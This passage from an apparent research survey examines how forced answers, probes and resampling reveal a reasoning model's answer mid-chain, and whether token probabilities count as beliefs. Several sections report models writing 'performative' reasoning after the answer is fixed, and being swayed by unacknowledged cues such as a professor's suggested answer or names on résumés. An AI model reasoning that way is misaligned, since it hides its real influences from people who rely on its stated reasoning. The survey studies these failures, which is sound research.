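On MMLU, forced answers and probes predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader could do so only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, the harder part of the GPQA science test, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Averaged over all positions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer correctly 88.0 percent of the time on MMLU and 67.8 percent on GPQA-Diamond.

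Boppana and colleagues also measured how much faster accuracy rose for the text reader than for the forced answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA-Diamond, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker. If all the methods end near perfect accuracy, a difference in slope mostly reflects how far apart their accuracies were at the start.

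Reasoning is "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided after its answer has become predictable. On a history question, for example, a probe gave one option a probability of more than 90 percent before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

The gap on easy questions is less striking than it looks, for two reasons. First, the text reader was instructed not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so it could hardly have matched the other methods at the start. Second, a forced answer taken before any reasoning shows only what the model answers without reasoning. If that answer is right nine times out of ten, it will usually match the final one, but the reasoning may still help correct the tenth.

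Reasoning sometimes corrects an answer that a probe has predicted with high confidence. On a question about Python 3, a probe became 90 percent confident in an answer that was right for Python 2. At the 38th step, the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Overall, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization about half as often when the probe had been at least 90 percent confident throughout (0.020 times per step, against 0.045). But these moments did not reliably come just before or just after a change in the probe's prediction.

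Forecasting questions fall between the two extremes. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's answer without reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning on 67 percent of test questions. Reasoning made the leading answer more probable in about two-thirds of cases, but raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

An early answer may also shape the reasoning that follows. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports that models from three families record how correct each option seems as they read a list of answer options. When the researchers altered this internal signal to favor a different option, the models wrote reasoning supporting that option. The pattern was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

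A forced-answer curve can also rise and then fall, which you can't see from the final answer alone. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studied whether reasoning models take "some" to mean "some but not all", as people often do. One model, EXAONE-Deep, accepted that interpretation in 61.5 percent of cases after 128 tokens of reasoning, but in 17.9 percent by the end.

### Differences between kinds of model

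*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probability of the final answer while eight models reasoned. Instruction-tuned models changed their initial answer in 25 percent of cases, and models trained directly to reason, such as Qwen3 32B, did so in 24 percent. Distilled models, which learn to reason by imitating a stronger model's texts, changed it in 65 percent, often with a sharp rise in the final answer's probability near the end.

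Part of that last figure probably reflects a failure to read the model's initial answer. The distilled Qwen 32B scored 19 percent on a common-sense test before reasoning, about what guessing among five options would give, and 86 percent afterward. An instruction-tuned Qwen of the same size scored 87 percent without reasoning. The distilled model also scored 86 percent without reasoning on a reading comprehension test, so it could answer directly in some cases. Recording the option mass at the first cut would help show whether the model was uncertain or just unlikely to output an answer letter at that point.

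Lewis-Lim and colleagues then added cues, either a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and tracked the probability of the cued option in cases where the model adopted it. In the models trained directly to reason, that probability started high and stayed high, even when the model openly credited the cue in its reasoning. In two small distilled models, it rose during the reasoning, even when the model never acknowledged the cue. So whether a model mentions a cue in its reasoning is not a reliable sign of whether the cue influenced the answer through that reasoning.

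The result for the distilled models needs support from another method, because the curve would also climb if the initial reading had failed. One of the two models scored only 20 percent on the common-sense test before reasoning.

### Resampling from points in the reasoning

The researcher can also let the model continue from each cut many times and count the answers it reaches. This resampling shows where the reasoning is likely to end, while a forced answer shows what the model would say now. The two can differ widely. Before a long calculation, a model might give each of four options a forced probability of about 0.25, yet reach the right answer in 95% of its continuations.

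Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling to trace the influence of cues that the reasoning does not mention. They gave a distilled Qwen 14B model MMLU questions with and without a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. From 100 answers in each condition, they found 40 questions on which the sentence raised the share of answers choosing the named option by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one reasoning text that reached the named option without mentioning the professor.

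They then added the first sentence of that text to a version of the question that left out the professor's opinion, and drew 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. Since the opinion was no longer in the prompt, it could affect the continuations only through the sentences it had helped produce. The share of continuations that reached the option the professor had named usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase.

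Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At each step a model chooses which fact to recall, how to describe it and whether to go back and check, and the cue slightly raises the probability of choices that favor one option. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a cue. These small effects can add up. If D starts with a probability of 0.10 and each of 20 steps raises its log odds by 0.1, its probability ends at 0.45, although no step adds more than 0.025.

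They found a similar pattern in hiring decisions by Qwen3 8B, where the names on otherwise identical résumés suggested different genders and ethnicities. The names changed how often the reasoning included certain kinds of remark, such as that the candidate was too senior, and those remarks changed the decision. In a statistical model, the remarks accounted on average for 77.5 percent of the difference in outcomes between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a white man. The result was significant for five of the eight résumés.

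*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* applied the same method to the two kinds of cue described earlier, made-up evidence and a bare answer. For each kind, the researchers took 20 reasoning texts that followed the cue without mentioning it. They cut the texts every four sentences and drew 30 continuations from each cut, 28,870 in total. The wrong option first reached a probability of 0.5 at a median of 35% of the way through the text with made-up evidence, compared with 72% with a bare answer.

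A false finding may take effect earlier than a bare answer because it gives the model an argument to build on from the start. In texts that resisted the cue, the change also came earlier with false evidence, where the wrong option's probability fell to 0.5 at a median position of 0.29, compared with 0.55 for the bare answer.

Linzmayer and Elhadad's study did not include matched texts written without a cue, and they acknowledge that the late rise may just be the point at which the model normally commits to an answer. Each text in the main analysis was selected because it ended with the wrong option, so its curve had to end high whether or not the cue had influenced the text. With 30 continuations per cut, the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.09, so random variation could make a curve reach 0.5 too early.

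Using all the cued texts, whatever answer they reached, would avoid the selection problem. When a model reasons without a cue, the resampled probability of an option may rise in some texts and fall in others, but the formula for p(D) above implies that its average over all texts must stay the same at every cut. In Example 1, the average for D would stay at 0.10. If texts written *with* the user's remark raise that average when moved to the question without it, the remark must have acted through the reasoning.

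Resampling takes much more computation than forcing answers. For a text of 3,000 tokens with 20 cuts, the model has to produce about 20 tokens for forced answers, but about 3 million to draw 100 continuations from every cut. A practical compromise is to read forced answers at every cut and resample at a few.

### Outside claims in the model's internal activity

Researchers have also looked for a cue's effect on a model's internal activity as it reasons. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models false claims such as "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York", followed by a question. They took the model's internal activity at many points in its reasoning and inserted it into a separate prompt that made the model describe it in words. They then counted how often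 "Paris" and "New York" appeared in the descriptions. The resulting score runs from −1, when only the false answer appears, to 1, when only the true one does.

| What the prompt adds | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, without a source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
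| The claim, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The neutral mention lowered the score much less than the claim did, so the presence of the words in the prompt does not explain most of the effect. Strengthening the activity linked to the less prominent answer moved the final logits toward that answer in 67 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

These readings can be hard to interpret because internal activity also reflects what the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested Qwen3.5 4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6 percent of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, little better than chance. With a different model and probe on MMLU, the final answer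 was much easier to read than the next option mentioned, even before the reasoning had named any option. An early reading can therefore reflect the next option the model will mention in one experiment and its final answer in another.

### What a forced answer measures

The main objection to forced answers is that the researcher puts the model in an artificial state by making it answer as if it had finished reasoning. The forced answer may be a new guess based on incomplete reasoning, and may be weak evidence of how the model would have continued.

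Some results support this. In the distilled 14B and 32B models that Boppana and colleagues tested, forced answers became worse predictors of the final answer in the second half of the reasoning, even though the model was getting closer to giving it. *Entertain, then Cancel* excluded 1,163 of one model's reasoning texts because they produced an invalid answer at one or more cuts. Macar and colleagues found a related problem when they inserted sentences into a model's reasoning. In one scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines in 24.5 percent of cases, compared with 11.4 percent for sentences the model itself had produced at that point.

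A researcher can detect the worst failures by recording the option mass at every cut, trying two or three answer openings, and checking that the forced answer after the complete reasoning matches the one the model wrote. If the researcher has to drop some texts, every point on the curve should use the same remaining texts. Otherwise, the curve could move just because the sample changed.

A forced answer may also measure only what the text implies. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that when models receive a completed chain of reasoning, they tend to copy the answer stated in it instead of following the steps again. When the researchers stopped models as they reasoned, fewer than 5 percent of the eventually correct answers were already correct after the first step, so this copying doesn't imply that the answer was there from the start.

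One control is to give the same partial text to a second model. In *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), GPT-4o mini read DeepSeek's reasoning and produced a distribution over the answers DeepSeek might give. If the second model's distribution matches the forced answers, the text alone can explain them. The second model also has its own knowledge of the question, so the researcher should read its distribution without the reasoning to see how far the text moves it. A simpler control is to predict the last option the text mentioned. Forced answers that do no better than this rule may only be following the latest sentence.

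The objection applies only partly to measuring influence, because the researcher interrupts the reasoning in the same way with and without the cue. But the two conditions differ in both the prompt and the reasoning text, so the researcher can swap the texts between the prompts to separate their effects. In this invented example, the researcher forces an answer halfway through the reasoning and records the probability of D.

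| | Text written without the cue | Text written with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| No cue in the prompt | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| User suggests D in the prompt | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The text written with the cue raises the log odds of D against the rest by 0.81 when the remark is absent from the prompt and by 0.67 when it is present. The remark adds 0.68 with the text written without the cue and 0.54 with the text written with it. On average, slightly more than half of the total shift of 1.35 is in the reasoning by this point, and deleting the remark would not remove that part.

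## When the probabilities may be called beliefs

If a user's remark raises the probability of D from 0.10 to 0.30, the model has become more likely to answer D. Concluding that it also believes D more strongly requires further evidence. Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*. Someone with a credence of 0.30 that a metal is tin should give answers and make choices that fit this figure in many situations, not only when a question lists tin as option D.

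### From a token to a belief

The argument from "the model gives D a probability of 0.30" to "the model believes to degree 0.30 that the metal is tin" has four premises:

1. The rescaled probability of the token D shows how ready the model is to give that answer, whatever words it might use.
2. In giving the answer, the model affirms a proposition, meaning something that can be true or false.
3. The model's readiness to affirm a proposition depends on how likely it takes the proposition to be, and on little else.
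4. Taking the proposition to be likely is a belief, which means a state that represents the world, aims at truth and guides what the model does.

Option mass and comparisons with written answers test the link between the token and the answer. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the other steps.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a way of reading credences from next-token probabilities. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any proposition. They add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes" and "sure", and of all those that dissent. Then

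credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose the assenting replies have a total probability of 0.54 and the dissenting ones 0.18. The remaining 0.28 goes to replies that do neither, such as a statement that the model cannot discuss the matter. The credence is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.18), or 0.75.

On this account, a model can yield such a number without having beliefs. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. A base model's internal states work properly if they help predict text, true or not, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally have no beliefs. Training that rewards truthful replies can give those states truth as an aim, and then they may be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit a difficulty with this, which is that human raters reward what they think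 is true.

A larger difficulty is that the same training distorts the numbers. As Wagner and Abend point out, a reward attaches to a single reply and not to a distribution, so the reward is highest when the best reply has all the probability. Developers add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model. When training strikes the best balance between the two, the log odds between two replies are

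log odds after training = log odds before training + (r₁ − r₂) / β

where r₁ and r₂ are the average rewards of the replies and β is the weight of the penalty. Take the earlier example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct forecast. "Heads" earns 0.6 on average and "tails" earns 0.4. If the model gave "heads" a probability of 0.60 before training, it gives 0.69 afterward with a β of 0.5, and 0.99 with a β of 0.05. The model's information about the coin is the same in both cases, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.99 comes entirely from a setting that the developer chose.

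### The case against reading credences from tokens

Keeling and Street (2024) consider the same formula in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* and reject it, although neither paper cites the other. They think researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally, and that models may well have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Their main worry is that the usual techniques might fail to measure credences even if models have them.

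Token probabilities attach to pieces of text and credences attach to propositions, so some principle has to connect them. Keeling and Street try three principles. The first uses the probability of "yes" alone, which is too low because "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition. The second adds the probabilities of the synonyms, but some probability goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the totals for "yes" and "no" add up to less than 1. The third, used by Hofweber and colleagues, divides each total by the combined total for "yes" and "no". This leaves out "probably", "unlikely" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to merge a probability of 70% on "yes" and 12% on "probably" into one credence.

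Hofweber and colleagues discuss hedged replies and deliberately exclude them. They want to test whether a model's "I am quite sure" matches its credence, and counting the phrase toward the credence would partly settle that in advance. Leaving hedges out also has a limited effect on the credence. If hedges hold 0.12 of the probability in the example above, the credence is 0.64 when they all count as dissent and 0.79 when they all count as assent. With an option mass of 0.97, the range would be much narrower. But a prompt that requires a single letter produces a high option mass partly by suppressing hedges, so a narrow range there doesn't show that the model had no doubts.

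The objection that these probabilities depend on wording is harder to answer. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, yet a model can answer "yes" to them with different probabilities, and any rule that picks one wording is arbitrary. Human beliefs also vary with how they are measured, as a speaker points out in the blog dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026). So dependence on wording can't by itself show that a model has no credences, but it does mean that one wording is not enough to measure them.

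Keeling and Street view sampling somewhat more favorably, provided that the temperature is 1 and no rule cuts off unlikely tokens. But we still lack a reason to expect the shares of sampled answers to reflect the model's credences. A single stated probability is worse evidence, because the model might have stated several others.

Later papers reach different conclusions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model that writes "tin" affirms nothing, and no formula for combining tokens can change that. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy key conditions in them. Wilder, in *Do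 LLMs have beliefs?*, takes the practical view that attributing beliefs to a system is productive when its behavior is coherent enough to support predictions.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make the most useful proposal for someone with a model to measure, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for beliefs in an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false, and ask that it be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing the model's output. A representation can meet each of these four standards to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because the standard methods for people don't transfer. You can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one would win them a dollar, but a model can't receive the dollar. They also wrote that models do not plan over long periods, which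 is no longer a safe assumption. A model that edits files and runs programs makes choices that succeed or fail depending on the facts, so those choices provide evidence about its beliefs that option letters don't.

### Whether the answers fit together

Credences in a statement and its negation should sum to 1. The probabilities in a single answer distribution always do, because they are rescaled, so the researcher has to ask about the statement and its negation separately. Li, He and Li did this in September 2026 with the 160 texts described earlier (100 sentence pairs and 60 biomedical research questions). Every prompt said that exactly one of the three labels applied, and asking about each label and its negation gave 480 pairs of answers. The average miss below is how far the sum of the two probabilities was from 1, on average.

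| | Average miss | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 11.9% | 10 | 47 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 1 | 31 |

Random variation between identical requests would produce a miss of only about 0.006 for Qwen's first token and 0.013 for Jev. Greater confidence doesn't explain Jev's better score either. On the 253 pairs where Jev and the first-token reading gave similar probabilities to the plain statement, the average miss was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for the first-token reading. Jev's misses shrank to 0.018 where it was most confident, but Qwen's first-token misses stayed at 0.272.

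One reading of Qwen errs toward rejecting both statements, and the other errs toward accepting both. The two readings can't both be the model's credences, and perhaps neither is.

Accounts differ on what incoherence implies about belief. Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a rule that believers ought to follow, not as part of what a credence is, so a model that rejects both a statement and its negation may still have beliefs, though irrational ones. They derive the rule from the aim of truth, using an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. For example, Qwen's first-token averages for "entailment" were 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for its negation. Raising both by 0.235 gives 0.345 and 0.655, which sum to 1. The coherent pair is closer to the truth either way, since the total squared error falls from 0.97 to 0.86 if the statement is true and from 0.35 to 0.24 if it is false.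 Herrmann and Levinstein, by contrast, treat coherence as part of what makes a representation belief-like, so on their view a large departure from coherence is a reason to doubt that the probabilities reflect a belief at all.

A model can be well calibrated and still give incoherent answers, because calibration is averaged over many questions, while coherence depends on how the answers about a single item fit together. In this invented example, a model is perfectly calibrated on both forms of the question.

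| | Statement is true | Probability of the statement | Probability of the negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the items | 90% of the time | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The other half | 10% of the time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The statements are true half of the time overall, which matches their probability of 0.5. The negations assigned 0.1 are true 10% of the time, and those assigned 0.9 are true 90% of the time. Yet for every item, the probabilities of the statement and its negation add up to 0.4 above or below 1. Coherence doesn't guarantee useful probabilities either. As Li, He and Li note, a system that assigned 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation would pass all their tests but give the user no information.

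The experiment covers only one ordinary language model, with its reasoning turned off. Li, He and Li cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation were almost perfectly complementary, so the failure is not universal. Some of the incoherence may also be sensitivity to wording. Replacing "not X" with "either Y or Z", which means the same when there are three labels, changed Qwen's first-token probabilities by 0.106 on average.

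A study of influence can add this test with little extra work. If the user's remark makes a model more confident that the metal is tin, "yes" should become more likely when the model is asked whether the metal is tin, and less likely by about the same amount when it is asked whether the metal is not tin. If "yes" becomes more likely in both cases, the remark has made the model more agreeable, and the rise in D is little evidence that the model has become more confident that the metal is tin.

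### Whether different ways of asking agree

Two fair dice sum to 7 in six of their 36 equally likely results, more often than to any other number. Mondal and colleagues tested whether models answer questions about such facts correctly and, separately, whether the facts shape the text they write. In the explicit test, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the probability that the dice sum to 7. In the implicit test, the prompt describes the roll and ends with "The sum of their faces is equal to", and the researchers read the probability of each number from 2 to 12 as the next token. If these probabilities matched the dice, 7 would get about 0.17 and 2 about 0.03.

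The ten open-weight models generally did well on the explicit questions and much worse on the implicit ones. When a prompt left only one possible result, for example by saying that the roll was even and below the middle value, every model gave that result the highest probability. When several results remained, the models often favored an unlikely one. Mentioning an earlier roll also changed the probabilities, though it should not have. Llama 3.3 70B spread its probability almost evenly over the faces of a single die, but after a sentence reporting an earlier roll, it leaned toward repeating that number or toward avoiding it. Low option mass cannot explain these results, since unexpected tokens received on average no more than about 2 percent of the probability in the dice prompts.

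Mondal and colleagues suggest that one could read the next-token probabilities as the model's credences about the outcome. On that reading, the models' credences contradict their statements about the same dice. But the number after "equal to" may not be a forecast. A model that continues a story has to produce some result, and results in stories don't occur as often as they do with real dice. A model trained to give its best single guess might put all its probability on 7, which is a sensible guess but far too confident as a credence. Such training would explain a distribution that is too sharp, but not one that peaks on an unlikely result. Toney and Wails, in *Certain but not Probable?*, likewise distinguish a model's certainty about a token from the probability of the outcome that the token names.

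Another scenario from Mondal and colleagues gives the clearest reason not to equate token probabilities with credences. The prompt described several lettered outcomes as equally likely and left the model to complete the choice. With two outcomes, the models gave A a probability between 0.72 and 0.99 instead of 0.50. With six, they gave it between 0.24 and 0.79 instead of 0.17. The correct figure follows directly from the prompt, and the models could state it when asked. The token probabilities here mostly show a bias toward the first option.

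Even an ideal reasoner's stated probabilities differ from its credences. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a credence as a comparative confidence that shows up in bets and other choices, while a statement about probability is a claim that someone may believe or doubt. A person who has tested a biased coin can be almost certain that its chance of heads is 60%, and have a credence of 0.6 that the next toss will be heads. When a model writes "60%", it reports the chance rather than a credence. The two ought to agree in a rational agent, but nothing guarantees that they will, so a study that measures both should report them separately.

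### Whether the inside of the model agrees

A low output probability doesn't show that a model lacks the information. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers of a model's internal activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured a model's knowledge of a question by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. In three open-weight models, the probes' scores revealed more knowledge than any score based on the models' outputs, by a relative average of 40 percent. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

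The researcher trains the probe on correct answers, so it learns to predict what is true rather than what the model believes. If the model firmly believes a common misconception, training penalizes the probe for reporting it. Such a probe can reveal knowledge that the outputs miss, but it is poorly suited to detecting false beliefs, which are what a misleading cue would produce. In many cases, the probe's advantage comes mainly from better calibration on uncertain answers, rather than from a larger number of confident correct answers.

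Activity that predicts the truth need not be a belief either. Keeling and Street observe that a probe could succeed by detecting the model's desires, if those happened to correlate with the facts. To rule out such cases, researchers have to show that the model uses the representation the probe detects, by altering it and checking that the answers change. A probe should also work on new material. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) tested two well-known probing methods and found that they failed to generalize in basic ways, for example from plain statements to negated ones.

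More recent probes do better. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria to probes of whole layers and of smaller components called attention heads. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and shifting a model's internal activity along a probe's direction reliably changed its behavior. Probes trained on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. This is the best evidence so far that some models contain something belief-like. It doesn't depend on output probabilities, so it doesn't justify treating the probability of the letter D as a belief.

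### Believing and saying

An answer distribution measures what a model is disposed to say in one conversation, so it can't show whether the model has changed its mind or is going along with the user. Suppose two models have identical token probabilities, and the user's remark raises the probability of D from 0.10 to 0.30 in both. The first model may have treated the remark as evidence about the metal, while the second still believes just as firmly that the metal is copper but repeats the user's answer more often.

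Hofweber and colleagues concede that their definition covers only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that has learned to assert the opposite of what it believes. They are not sure it makes sense to talk about a model's beliefs apart from its text. Under their formula, the deferential model's credence in tin rose as the model became more likely to say the metal is tin. That credence may not have risen under Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, because the model's internal marking of "the metal is tin" could be the same as before.

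Other measurements can separate the two models, though none does so conclusively.

| Test | If the model's belief has changed | If the model only defers |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about something that follows from the metal's being tin | The answer shifts to fit tin | The answer stays the same |
| Tell the model that the user will never see the reply | D still gains | D gains less |
| Let the model act on its answer in a task that works only with the right metal | It acts on tin more often | It goes on treating the metal as copper |
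| Probe the internal activity with and without the remark | "The metal is tin" looks truer | The reading stays the same |

Shapira and colleagues got an ambiguous result from the second test. The effect of the user's claim did not diminish, which is consistent with either a real change of belief or a trained habit of agreeing. Internal readings are ambiguous too. In tests by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, false claims shifted the models' internal activity toward the false answer. But a model that reads "the capital of France is New York" has to track both what is true and what is true according to the conversation, and a probe might pick up either.

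The most informative test is probably whether the model also accepts a claim's consequences. Suppose a user claims that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A model that has come to believe this should also become more likely to say that the Australian parliament meets in Sydney. This shift is less expected from a model that only defers to the user, particularly if the user would not notice the connection. A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, because a model as incoherent as Qwen's first-token reading suggests might come to believe that Sydney is the capital without becoming more likely to say that parliament meets there.

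### What a writer may claim

Suppose D stands for tin, as in the earlier example, and each row of the table adds to the evidence in the rows above.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| D is more probable with the remark than without it, beyond the noise floor and with high option mass | "With the remark in the prompt, the model is more likely to answer D." |
| Tin gains at other letters, in other wordings and in freely written replies, and gains more than after a neutral mention | "The remark makes the model favor tin." |
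| In separate questions, "it is tin" gains and "it is not tin" loses by a similar amount, and stated probabilities move the same way | "The model's answers consistently treat tin as more probable." |
| Answers about the consequences shift as well, and so do choices in tasks, whoever will see the reply | "The model behaves as if it believed more strongly that the metal is tin." |
| An internal representation shifts toward tin, and altering that representation changes the answers | "The model believes more strongly that the metal is tin", with the account of belief named. |

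Someone who agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that the outputs mean nothing can reject the last claim whatever the measurements show, so the writer should name the account it relies on. A writer who has the behavioral evidence and wants one word for it can use "quasi-belief", a philosophers' term that leaves open whether the model really believes anything. The wording matters less for hidden influence. If the remark makes the model favor tin and the explanation leaves the remark out, the influence is hidden whether or not the model believes its answer.
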